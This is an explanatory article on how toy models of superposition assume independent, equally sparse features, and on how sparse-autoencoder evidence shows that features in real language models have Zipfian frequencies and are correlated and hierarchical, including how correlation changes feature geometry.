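# Independent, equally sparse features in toy models of superposition, and the correlated, hierarchical features of real language models

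## What do toy models of superposition assume about features?

A neural network converts its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, do this for every token (a word or part of a word), with hundreds or thousands of numbers per token at each layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. They usually describe them in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the current token being an apostrophe.

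Features are hard to study in a language model for two reasons. Nobody has a list of the features the model represents, so there is nothing to check a proposed list against. The model also probably represents more features than its activations have dimensions (one for each number in an activation), so features have to share dimensions. This is called superposition. Researchers study it in toy models, which are small networks trained on synthetic data. They choose the features themselves, so they can check afterwards whether and how the network represents each one.

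In most toy models, the features occur independently of one another and equally often. Properties of real text are often correlated or hierarchical, and some are much more common than others. For example, a paragraph that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December, a poodle is always a dog, and commas are far more common than references to any particular person. How much these differences matter depends on the role the simpler assumptions play in the toy model.

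### Features as directions, and what happens when they overlap

Work on superposition usually starts from the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, each feature has a direction in activation space, and an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

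A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, and a feature that is present then also shows up faintly in the readout of absent features, an effect called interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives a formula for interference in which feature i, active with strength a, adds a spurious activation to feature j proportional to a times the dot product of their directions.

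In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) place three features, "rock", "paper" and "scissors", in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with directions (1/2, √3/2), (1/2, −√3/2) and (−1, 0). The features are in superposition because there are three of them in only two dimensions. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −1/2. If rock alone is present, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto each direction gives 1 for rock and −1/2 for each of the others. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, then makes the readout exact. If rock and paper are both present with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and the projections are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. After the ReLU, scissors is correctly 0, but rock and paper each come out at half their true strength. The readout is therefore exact as long as at most one of the three features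 is present at a time.

In a language model the directions are unknown, and the standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on activations from the small Pythia language models. Write h for one activation vector. The encoder computes

c = ReLU(Mh + a)

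where M is a matrix with one row for each hidden unit, or latent, and a is a bias. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Mᵀc, a sum of the rows of M weighted by how strongly each latent fired. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' activations times a constant α, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few latents. The rows of M have fixed length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking c and lengthening the rows. Later designs, usually called *TopK* SAEs, drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of latents active for each input. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) includes them in its audit of the method.

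Latents belong to the SAE and features to the network under study, but researchers hope that each latent matches one feature. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined fires mostly on apostrophes, and when they removed its contribution, the language model's score for a following "s" fell more than its score for any other token. The latent seems to match an apostrophe feature, but it does not fire on every apostrophe. Other latents respond to those in "we'll" or "don't". We cannot tell from the SAE alone whether the language model has one apostrophe feature or several.

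### The generator and the network

Most toy models are based on the one that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Gorton and Lewis call it "the standard theoretical model of superposition". It consists of a generator, which draws the synthetic data, and a small network, which must compress each sample through a bottleneck and then reconstruct it.

Each sample is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature i is zero with probability S_i, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its firing probability is therefore 1 − S_i. Each feature also has an importance I_i, which sets how much an error on that feature counts.

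The network compresses the n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then expands them again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Using the same matrix to compress and reconstruct the input makes clear which direction in the compressed space belongs to which feature. If the network doesn't represent a feature, the bias b can set that feature's output to its average value. For a feature in superposition, a negative bias can cancel small amounts of positive interference. Training minimises the squared error weighted by importance, the sum over samples and features of I_i(x_i − x′_i)².

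Elhage and colleagues argue that their synthetic data should have three properties. Features should be sparse, because most places in an image don't contain a dog's head and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. There should be more features than neurons, because a language model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. Features should also differ in importance, because a floppy ear detector greatly helps a network that must distinguish dog breeds, while another feature may barely change the loss.

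*Toy Models of Superposition* gives much less argument for two further properties. All features share one sparsity, S_i = S, which is the case the paper focuses on "in practice". The features are also independent, because the generator draws each number separately, but independence is not among the three assumptions the paper defends. Later, the paper draws some features in correlated and anticorrelated sets, so generators without independence also date from 2022. The paper describes its uniform distribution of strengths as arbitrary too, and notes that an exponential or power-law distribution would be just as natural.

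The first experiments train networks with two dimensions on five features of unequal importance, and the networks store more features when the data is sparser. With dense data, a network gives the two most important features a dimension each and ignores the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores the four most important features as two antipodal pairs, meaning that the two features in each pair point in exactly opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

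### Where independence enters the mathematics

The reason sparse data permits this lies in how the loss divides up. Because every feature is independently absent with probability S, a particular set of k active features has probability (1 − S)ᵏSⁿ⁻ᵏ. Elhage and colleagues group the samples by the number of active features and write the loss as

L = SⁿL₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿLₙ

where Lₖ collects the errors on samples with exactly k active features. L₀ is only a penalty on positive biases. As S approaches 1, the terms from L₂ onwards shrink much faster than L₁, so what remains to be explained is the loss on samples with a single active feature.

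Superposition adds little to the loss on samples with only one active feature. The loss on these samples, L₁, has two parts. One part falls as the network represents more features accurately, which *Toy Models of Superposition* calls feature benefit. The other is interference, which has the form ReLU(W_j·W_i x_i + b_j)² for an active feature i and an absent feature j. This term is zero if the dot product W_j·W_i is negative and the bias b_j is zero or negative. Without the ReLU, interference of either sign would raise the loss, and a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

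One of the paper's first models has twenty features. If each fires independently with probability 0.05, two or more are active in about 26% of samples. At a probability of 0.01, this falls to about 1.7%. The last two columns of the table exclude samples with no active features and compare twenty independent features with twenty features in ten fixed pairs, where both members of a pair are always present or absent together.

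| Firing probability | No feature active | Exactly one | Two or more | Two or more, among non-empty samples | The same share with ten fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 26.4% | 41% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 81.8% | 16.5% | 1.7% | 9.3% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 100% |

In the paired data, each feature is as rare as before, and the average number of active features is the same (0.2 per sample at a firing probability of 0.01). But there is no one-feature term, because every non-empty sample has at least two active features. Making the features rarer only produces more empty samples, so the two-feature term replaces the one-feature term at every level of sparsity. The argument from sparsity therefore depends on independence as well.

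*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), a study of the same toy model, shows the effect on a single decision. When one feature already has a dimension to itself, the network can either leave a second feature out or store it in the opposite direction along the same dimension. If the network leaves it out, the error is that of guessing a constant. If the network stores it, there is no error unless both features fire. The activation then holds only their difference, so the readout of the weaker feature is zero and the readout of the stronger one is too small by the weaker one's value.

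If feature strengths are uniform between 0 and 1 and the features are equally important, the general expressions for the loss simplify. Leaving out a feature with firing probability p gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. The antipodal pair gives a loss of P/3, where P is the probability that both features fire. For independent features, P = p², so the pair has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.01, its loss is about a hundred times smaller. For two features that always fire together, P = p, so the pair's loss is p/3, which is higher than the loss from leaving one out, however sparse the features are. These are only two of the arrangements open to the network, and it may find better ones when features are correlated.

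### Regular shapes from identical features

The most striking results of Elhage and colleagues come from what they call uniform superposition, where all features are independent, equally sparse and equally important. The last condition drops one of the three properties they had argued for, that features vary in importance. They trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions over a range of sparsities, and measured how many dimensions the network used per represented feature.

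One might expect the answer to fall smoothly as the data became sparser. Instead the curve lingers at 1 and then at 1/2. At the second level the features have formed antipodal pairs, two to a dimension, and this arrangement persists over a wide range of sparsities. To see what lay behind the rest of the curve the authors defined the dimensionality of a single feature,

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵ_i·Wⱼ)²

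where Ŵ_i is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how strongly every feature, including i itself, projects onto that direction. For a member of an antipodal pair D is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the rock-paper-scissors triangle it is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

When the authors plotted D for every feature, the values clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction turned out to belong to a regular shape:

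- 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions)
- 2/3 for a triangle
- 1/2 for an antipodal pair
- 2/5 for a pentagon
- 3/8 for a square antiprism (eight features in three dimensions, like a cube with its top face twisted)

The network maps features it did not learn to the zero vector. Larger arrangements of features often split into smaller shapes that lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in one plane and an antipodal pair along the remaining axis, and the two groups do not interfere with each other.

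The one-feature term explains a good part of this. If the represented features all have length 1, equal importance and no bias, feature benefit is constant and only interference is left to minimise. This amounts to spreading points over a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible, which is similar to the Thomson problem in physics of finding how electrons on a sphere would settle. Symmetric solutions do well because the features are interchangeable. That reason no longer holds if one feature has a different frequency or two features are correlated.

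Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition in the real world "is almost certainly non-uniform", that they were far from a comprehensive theory of the non-uniform case, and that the geometry might be partly a quirk of the toy model. They thought superposition itself was likely to carry over to real networks, but were much less certain about the geometry. They hoped the non-uniform case would often be a distorted version of the uniform one, and found some encouragement in a small experiment with one rarer feature.

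A second limit, unrelated to correlation, is that the shapes appear when there are few active features and few dimensions. Guo and colleagues trained the same model with 10,000 independent features, of which 50 were active in an average sample. Samples in that model almost never have exactly one active feature, so the one-feature term cannot be the full explanation. Elhage and colleagues had a partial answer. If features form small, mutually perpendicular groups, a feature is affected only by other active features in its own group, and it can still be rare for two features in a group to be active together even when the sample has many active features.

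Guo and colleagues instead use a statistical description, treating the feature directions as nearly perpendicular and the interference on any one feature as random noise. The variance of this noise is roughly proportional to the number of active features divided by the width m. When m is small, the network represents some features properly and drops the rest, even though all the features are identical. It represents more as m grows, and represents all of them once m reaches a critical width proportional to E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. Beyond that width, the loss rises roughly with the square of E, much as the loss from an antipodal pair rises with p².

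Independence serves a somewhat different purpose at this scale. Because the active features are drawn at random, which features fire together is unrelated to which directions overlap, so it is plausible to treat their combined interference as noise. If related features fired together and also had related directions, the interference would have a pattern. The paper lists this among its limitations, since it covers correlation only where every pair of features is related in the same way.

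### Why the simplification was reasonable

The simplest defence of assuming identical, independent features is that it leaves only three settings to choose: n, m and S. Elhage and colleagues found that, for the uniform results, the exact value of n hardly matters once it is much larger than m, and doubling m just doubles the number of features the network learns, so S is the main setting left to vary. Without independence, 400 features have 79,800 pairwise probabilities of firing together, and more for triples, and in 2022 there was no obvious source of realistic values.

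The simple model can also be partly solved. For two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues computed the exact loss of the natural arrangements and confirmed that the best one changes abruptly as sparsity and importance vary. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind derived the expected loss of the same case for all weights, leaving out the bias. His solution revealed an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had not expected. When both features are important and not very sparse, they can point in the same direction, so the network cannot distinguish them.

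Ivanov and colleagues later extended the geometric analysis by studying the matrix WWᵀ, which does not change when the features are relabeled. They show that its eigenvalues encode the shapes. The eigenvalue is 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the antipodal pair, and the reciprocals are again the dimensionalities 2/3 and 1/2. They also prove that when the features use up the available capacity, each settles into a single eigenspace, and they use this result to classify the shapes that earlier work had found by experiment.

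Choosing the features also lets the researcher determine exactly which ones the network represents, in which directions, and how badly they interfere. This makes the results easy to check. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of the original paper before it appeared, and in 2026 *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reproduced the two-feature antipodal case exactly. Knowing the features also makes experiments cleaner. Gorton and Lewis, using 100 equally sparse and equally important features in 20 dimensions, could raise or lower superposition by changing the sparsity and measure its amount directly from the weights. When they moved to ResNet18, an image classifier, they had no list of features and had to use the reconstruction error of SAEs as a proxy.

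In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have found the months of the year arranged in a circle and related features clustered together inside language models, whereas the uniform toy model would lead one to expect small regular polytopes, with related and unrelated features treated alike. Prieto and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the data, because they think realistic features are not the sparse, uncorrelated variables of the standard generator. This claim about how features occur in actual text needs evidence from trained models.

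## How do features in trained language models actually occur?

Prieto and colleagues' claim is hard to check without a list of the model's features. Researchers have instead counted how often SAE latents fire and which ones fire together. These counts are indirect evidence about features, but they are most of the available evidence.

### How often latents fire

In practice, a few SAE latents fire constantly and most fire rarely. If every feature had the same firing probability, as in the standard toy model, and every latent matched one feature, all latents would fire about equally often. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. The SAEs read the second layer's residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output. Peter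 and Søgaard ranked the latents by how often they fired on 100,000 tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and fitted a power law.

In the middle of the ranking, frequency falls with rank as a power law with an exponent between −1.00 and −1.20. With an exponent of −1, the latent at rank 10,000 fires a hundredth as often as the one at rank 100, and with −1.2, about 1/250 as often. The rarest latents fire even less often than the power law predicts. The fit has an R² of 0.868 to 0.887, which is not very impressive for a ranking, since sorted frequencies fall whether or not they follow a power law.

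An exact power law also cannot hold for the most common latents. The largest SAE has 256 latents active on each token, and with an exponent of −1 the top latent would have to fire about 22 times per token. The curve has to flatten near the top, and Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, uses a form of Zipf's law that allows for this:

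frequency ∝ 1 / (rank + β)^α

This curve has an R² of 0.982 when fitted to publicly released SAEs, and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. For activations as wide as those of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, α is about 1.0 and β is about 6.8. The rarest latents again fall below the curve.

In an SAE with 32,768 latents, of which 32 fire on an average token, each latent would fire on about 0.1% of tokens if all were equally common. Under Ayonrinde's curve, the most common latent fires on about half of all tokens, the hundredth most common on 3.6%, and the ten-thousandth on 0.04%. About 480 latents, or 1.5% of the total, account for half of all firing.

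Ayonrinde also tested the Zipf curve experimentally. His *Feature Choice* SAEs fix in advance how many tokens in each batch a latent may fire on. He compared an equal allocation with one that follows the Zipf curve, using the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The equal allocation was a reasonable alternative because a firing carries the most information when all latents are equally common. The Zipf allocation scored over 10% higher on loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

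This is better evidence than the fits, because an allocation that suited the SAE but not the language model would have scored badly. But it compares Zipf's law with only one alternative, so another uneven curve might do as well or better. Ayonrinde's recipe also starts from SAEs whose training already gave extra help to latents that fired much less often than the Zipf curve predicts, which may have favoured the Zipf allocation.

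In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three retrieval models, which turn queries and documents into vectors so that a computer can match them. They treated the latents as words and ranked documents with BM25, a standard formula that gives more weight to rarer words. For the two models that compress a text into a single vector, this ranked documents better than comparing the vectors did. They report that the latents have roughly Zipfian statistics across documents. Retrieval models don't generate text, but most of them start out as pre-trained language models, so the result suggests that the Zipfian pattern isn't limited to Gemma and GPT-2.

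### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

The most common features raise a separate problem for toy models because they aren't sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied "dense" latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Other researchers had suspected that SAE training produces these latents by accident, and some had added penalties to remove them.

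Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They found the subspace that the dense latents span, set that part of every activation to zero, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of rarer latents, the resulting SAE had many more dense latents than the first new one. So something in the activations themselves gives rise to dense latents.

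The density of some latents is easy to explain. One group tracks how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context, and every token has such a position. Another group, at layer 25, raises or lowers the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. In the early layers, many dense latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.

However, Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The retraining experiment cannot distinguish these mixtures from features that are themselves dense, because removing the subspace removes both. It shows that part of the activation space is active on a large share of tokens, but not how many features lie in that part.

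### Which latents fire together

If two latents fire independently, on shares p_i and p_j of tokens, they should fire together on a share p_i p_j. In a project from a 2024 summer research programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compared this prediction with how often latents actually fired together. They used SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and SAEs for Gemma-2-2b from the public Gemma Scope collection.

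The rates at which pairs of latents fire together are more spread out than independence predicts. Many pairs fire together less often than expected, and some more often. The group that fires together more often shrinks as the SAE gets wider. Clarke and colleagues conclude that most latents are independent and that a small fraction form clusters. One cluster contains the months of the year. Another contains latents for "one of", "some of" and "all of", the last two of which fire together on phrases such as "many of".

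The apparent strength of a correlation depends a good deal on the measure. Suppose a "dog" latent fires on 1% of tokens, and a "poodle" latent fires on 0.01% of tokens, only when "dog" also fires. The table compares this pair with two independent latents of the same frequencies.

| Measure | Independent pair | "Poodle" and "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Joint firing, relative to what independence predicts | 1 | 100 |
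| Phi coefficient (the correlation of two yes/no variables) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Jaccard similarity (both fire ÷ at least one fires) | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Overlap coefficient (both fire ÷ the rarer one fires) | 0.01 | 1 |

Clarke and colleagues built their clusters from Jaccard similarity, partly so that a latent would not count as strongly linked to another just because it fires whenever the other does. They then dropped weak links until the largest cluster had at most 200 members, and called a latent isolated if it had no links left. "Most latents are independent" therefore means that most latents have no strong links by this measure. Latents could still have a very large number of weak correlations, and many strict implications like the one from "poodle" to "dog".

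Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, measured co-occurrence at a coarser scale, counting two latents as occurring together if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through Gemma-2-2b, with an SAE of about 16,000 latents at layer 12. When they grouped the latents by phi coefficient, one group fired mainly on code and mathematics and another on English prose. Latents that occur in the same documents also tend to point in similar directions.

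In two tests, Li and colleagues found that this match was 954 and 74 standard deviations from the results for shuffled labels and random directions. Those figures rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the match, because with thousands of latents even a modest match would be many standard deviations from random. The use of blocks also limits the comparison with toy models, because interference happens between features active on the same token. Two independent latents that each fire on 1% of tokens will both fire on only 0.01% of tokens, but they will both fire in about 85% of 256-token blocks. Correlation across blocks therefore mostly shows that documents have topics.

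However, topics also produce correlation on single tokens. The clearest case is language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) ran text in 15 languages through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, with SAEs on the output of its feed-forward layers. Among about two million latents, they found 540 that fire on more than 10% of tokens in one language and at most half as often in any other. They report that latents for the same language frequently fire together.

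Two latents can be independent within French but correlated across a multilingual corpus. If each fires on 10% of French tokens and never elsewhere, then in a corpus with equal amounts of 15 languages, each fires on 0.67% of tokens. Independence would predict that they fire together on 0.0044% of tokens, but they do so on 0.067%, which is 15 times as often. This correlation comes entirely from the mixture of languages. Firing frequency also depends on the mixture, since each latent would fire 15 times as often in a corpus of only French. A feature's frequency and correlations therefore depend on both the model and the text, so there is no reason to expect one true value for either.

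### Dependence between neighbouring tokens

Toy generators usually draw each sample independently, whereas a language model processes tokens in order, and neighbouring sentences are probably about the same subject. Latents studied by Sun and colleagues give some evidence of this dependence inside a model. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, some dense latents fire on long unbroken runs of tokens. They often come in pairs with opposite directions, and activity switches from one latent to the other when the text changes subject. One pair at layer 12 seems to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

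Sun and colleagues tested whether the meaning of these latents changes between documents. They pushed the model's activations towards one member of a pair, let the model continue the text, and used a second language model to judge which member's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest effects, the judge could not decide in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. This may be because the model uses these directions to keep track of the current subject, whatever that is.

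This goes further than correlation between samples, since it suggests that some directions don't stand for one fixed property. But the evidence covers a small and unusual group of latents, and it doesn't show how strong the dependence is for ordinary sparse ones.

### Hierarchy

Many properties of text are hierarchical by definition. For example, every word that begins with "br" (the child property) also begins with "b" (the parent). But whether a language model has separate features for parent and child is an empirical question, and so is whether the parent's feature is active whenever the child's is.

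Pairs of latents that look like parent and child are easy to find. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found a latent that promotes next tokens beginning with "c" and fires on 14% of tokens, and another that promotes next tokens beginning with "cu" and fires on 0.6%. They identified both by the tokens each promotes, so the example doesn't show that the general latent fires whenever the specific one does.

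Another apparent hierarchy is actually a combination of two properties. In a comment on *Broken Latents*, a post about SAEs and features that occur together, Clarke describes latents for the days of the week and an apparent parent latent that fires when the day's token includes a leading space. When the parent and a day latent are both active, each has roughly half its usual strength. But "Monday" can also occur without the space, so the day doesn't imply the parent. An SAE may represent this kind of combination in much the same way as a hierarchy.

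Text embeddings, the vectors that represent whole documents, provide broader evidence. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* describes "feature families", hierarchical clusters of related latents. Most joint firing occurs between latents in the same family. We would expect this from a hierarchy, but related topics with no parent would also produce groups of latents that fire together.

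The best-known work on the subject studies the directions that represent features, not when the features are active. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Park, Choe and colleagues found in 2024 that hierarchical relations between concepts appear as right angles between their representations, and that categories form polytopes with their members at the corners. Clarke and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that categorical concepts form linear hierarchies in models such as Gemma.

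Right angles alone are weak evidence. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so unrelated concepts would also look perpendicular. A convincing test has to show that related concepts fit the predicted geometry better than unrelated ones treated in the same way. Even that result would describe how a model arranges its concepts, whereas the hierarchy in toy models is a rule about which features are active together. A model could arrange "dog" and "poodle" as predicted without activating "dog" every time it reads about a poodle.

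### What the autoencoder contributes to these figures

The figures so far describe SAE latents, which can differ from the model's features in all three properties. The simplest case is average frequency, which equals the average number of latents active on a token divided by the total number of latents. Researchers choose the total, and they also control the number active, directly in TopK SAEs and through a sparsity penalty in others.

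| Study | Model | Latents | Active per token | Average firing probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter and Søgaard | Gemma-2-2b, layer 2 | 16,384 to 65,536 | 64 to 256 | 0.39% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | about 16,000 | 41 | 0.25% |
| Clavié and colleagues | three retrieval models | 32,768 | 16 | 0.05% |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | about 131,000 | 32 | 0.02% |

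The average varies by a factor of 16, and in the TopK SAEs it would have been the same for any language model. We can therefore learn from these studies, at most, how unequal the frequencies are, not how rare a typical feature is.

The SAE also affects how unequal the feature frequencies appear. A latent cannot take negative values, so a feature that can point either way along a line needs two latents. Most of the latents that Sun and colleagues found firing on more than 30% of tokens belong to such pairs. A tally of latents therefore counts one very common feature as two less common ones. Feature splitting has a similar effect, since it replaces a common latent with several rarer ones.

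At the other end of the curve, latents that seldom fire get few training updates, which Ayonrinde says makes them less useful, so they fire even less. He cites one SAE with 34 million latents, of which 64.7% never fired, and another with 16 million, of which 90% never fired. With an added loss to revive inactive latents, the second figure was 7%. The steep fall among the rarest latents may therefore come largely from how the SAE is trained, not from the language model. Ayonrinde also suggests that the Zipf curve may arise partly because latents that happen to fire often early in training improve fastest. His comparison with equal allocation is evidence that this isn't the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out a contribution.

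Correlations measured between SAE latents can understate the correlations between the underlying features. Clarke and colleagues point to toy experiments in which SAEs learned a latent for each combination of properties instead of one for each property. If a "red" feature and a "square" feature become a single "red square" latent, the correlation between them disappears from the counts. This would also make latents look more independent in wider SAEs, which have more room for combinations. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports a related result for 256 synthetic features, which its SAE recovered clearly only when a measure of their co-occurrence was below about 1/√n, where n is the number of features (1/16 in this case). The most strongly correlated features may therefore be the least likely to have their own latents.

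Correlations between SAE latents can also be larger than those between the underlying features. The days of the week seem to form a circle in some models, and an SAE has to cover this two-dimensional feature with several latents, some of which fire together. Hierarchy is mainly underestimated, because in feature absorption a parent feature's latent stops firing when the child feature is present. Counts of which latents fire together would therefore miss that the child implies the parent.

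### Evidence that does not depend on an autoencoder

Word counts show unequal frequency without an SAE. English words follow the same form of Zipf's law, for which Ayonrinde gives an exponent of 1 and a β of 2.7, so the most common word occurs about 270 times as often as the thousandth. For the latents, with a β of 6.8, the ratio is about 130. The two curves are close to parallel beyond the first hundred or so ranks.

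This similarity is unsurprising in early layers. Li and colleagues note that many SAE latents there correspond to a single token, so those latents must be about as common as the token. Peter and Søgaard's SAEs read the second layer, so their power law may mostly reflect word frequency. That would not make the power law wrong, since a model that represents individual words does have features with Zipfian frequencies. It is unclear how far the pattern extends to more abstract features deeper in the model, where the evidence comes mainly from GPT-2 small.

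A second method uses text that people have labeled, for example by marking which sentences are in French or which words are nouns. Researchers can then count how often these properties occur, separately and together, without an SAE. Sun and colleagues compared latents with the part-of-speech labels of the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English. Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicted the firing of many dense latents in early layers with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This common property of text therefore corresponds reasonably well to latents that fire often.

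A label alone is not evidence of what a model represents, but interventions can provide some. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the latents for one language, Llama became worse at predicting text in that language, while its predictions in other languages changed relatively little. So the model seems to use directions tied to a language, and the mixture argument about French applies to those directions even if the latents' firing is measured badly.

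Supervised probes could do this more generally. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a labelled property from a model's activations. It could show, for example, whether activations on the word "poodle" carry the signal that distinguishes dogs from other animals. That would test whether a child feature implies its parent, without the risk of absorption. But researchers choose the properties, so probes cannot give the frequencies of all the features in a model. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

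Sparsity itself has some independent support. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) used sparse coding to estimate how many features are active. Sparse coding solves for the best combination of directions for each activation and needs no encoder. The token embeddings of BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2 or GPT-Neo models looked much sparser than random Gaussian data, and the later layers of four small BERT models looked much sparser than other non-sparse controls. On synthetic data, the method was accurate up to about 20 active features, but its estimates levelled off above that, so it cannot distinguish 30 from 100. Because it minimises the same kind of objective as an SAE, it may also merge correlated features.

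One comparison suggests that SAEs lose information about how concepts are related. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) measured the similarity of two concepts by how many active latents they share. This measure matched human judgements of how concepts are organised less closely than cosine similarity did, which compares vectors directly. Some loss is unsurprising, because a set of active latents leaves out how strongly each one fires and which latents point in similar directions. Still, the result is another reason to think that latents look less related than the concepts a model represents.

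### How firmly each property is established

Unequal frequency is the best supported of the three. It appears in every SAE discussed here, it matches word counts, and forcing latents to be equally common makes reconstructions worse. An exponent near −1 is a reasonable guess for the middle of the distribution. The shape of the tail is much less certain because SAE training interferes most there.

Features are also almost certainly correlated, since a text's language and subject each affect many features at once. The strength of these correlations is less certain, because the available figures depend on the measure, the width of the SAE and the text used, and could be too high or too low.

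Hierarchy is the most certain of these properties in language but the least well established in models. There are convincing examples of general and specific latents, but there is no count, across many labelled parent-child pairs and without an SAE, of how often a model represents the parent when the child is present.

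## How does correlation change the way a network arranges its features?

In the standard toy model, two features with overlapping directions rarely interfere, because they are rarely present in the same sample. Correlation changes how often they occur together. If two overlapping features always occur together, they interfere in every sample where they are present, whereas features that never occur together can share a dimension without interfering. Networks with enough dimensions therefore separate features that occur together and let features that exclude each other overlap. Networks with too few dimensions often put correlated features close together instead.

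### Features that always or never occur together

Elhage and colleagues tested this by changing how the features were generated while keeping the same small ReLU network. In a correlated set, a single random draw makes all the features absent with probability S and all of them present otherwise. Each present feature then gets its own strength between 0 and 1. An idealised example is a set containing fur, ears and eyes, which tend to appear together in pictures of animals. In an anticorrelated set, all the features are absent with probability S, and otherwise exactly one, chosen at random, is present. For the same S, each member of an anticorrelated pair is therefore present half as often as each member of a correlated pair.

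The first networks had only two dimensions, so each feature's direction could be plotted. The features in each pair ended up at right angles when there were two correlated pairs, and in opposite directions when there were two anticorrelated pairs. Both results fit the loss from placing two features in opposite directions, which rises with the probability that both fire and is zero if they never fire together.

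With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the features formed a hexagon in which the members of each pair sat side by side, 60 degrees apart. Six independent features do not form a hexagon in the same network. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose one pair is active, with strengths a and b. The features on either side of the pair receive interference of (b − a)/2 and (a − b)/2. The ReLU removes the negative one, and the other is small if the two strengths are similar. An independent feature firing alone with strength a would instead add a/2 to both of its neighbours. The members of an active pair do inflate each other's readouts, but shorter directions or a negative bias can correct for this on average.

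In a larger network, with ten dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features, the features within each set were almost perpendicular, and nearly all the overlap was between the sets. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. If language models arranged their features this way, the features active in a text on one subject might barely be in superposition with one another, even though the model as a whole had far more features than dimensions. Simple methods that assume perpendicular features might then work on text on that subject alone.

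### When correlated pairs merge

If the network has too little room to represent two correlated features, a and b, even in neighbouring directions, it can merge them. It then stores only their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discards the difference, (a − b)/√2.

The simplest case has one dimension and two equally important features that always fire together, with probability p. As before, leaving one feature out gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, and an antipodal pair gives p/3. If the network merges the features, each output is the average of the two strengths, and the loss is p/12. This is about a quarter of the loss from either alternative when the features are rare, and lower than both at every firing probability below 1. Merging works poorly for rare independent features, because whenever one fires alone, both outputs are half its strength. The loss from merging them is about p/3, compared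 with p²/3 for an antipodal pair.

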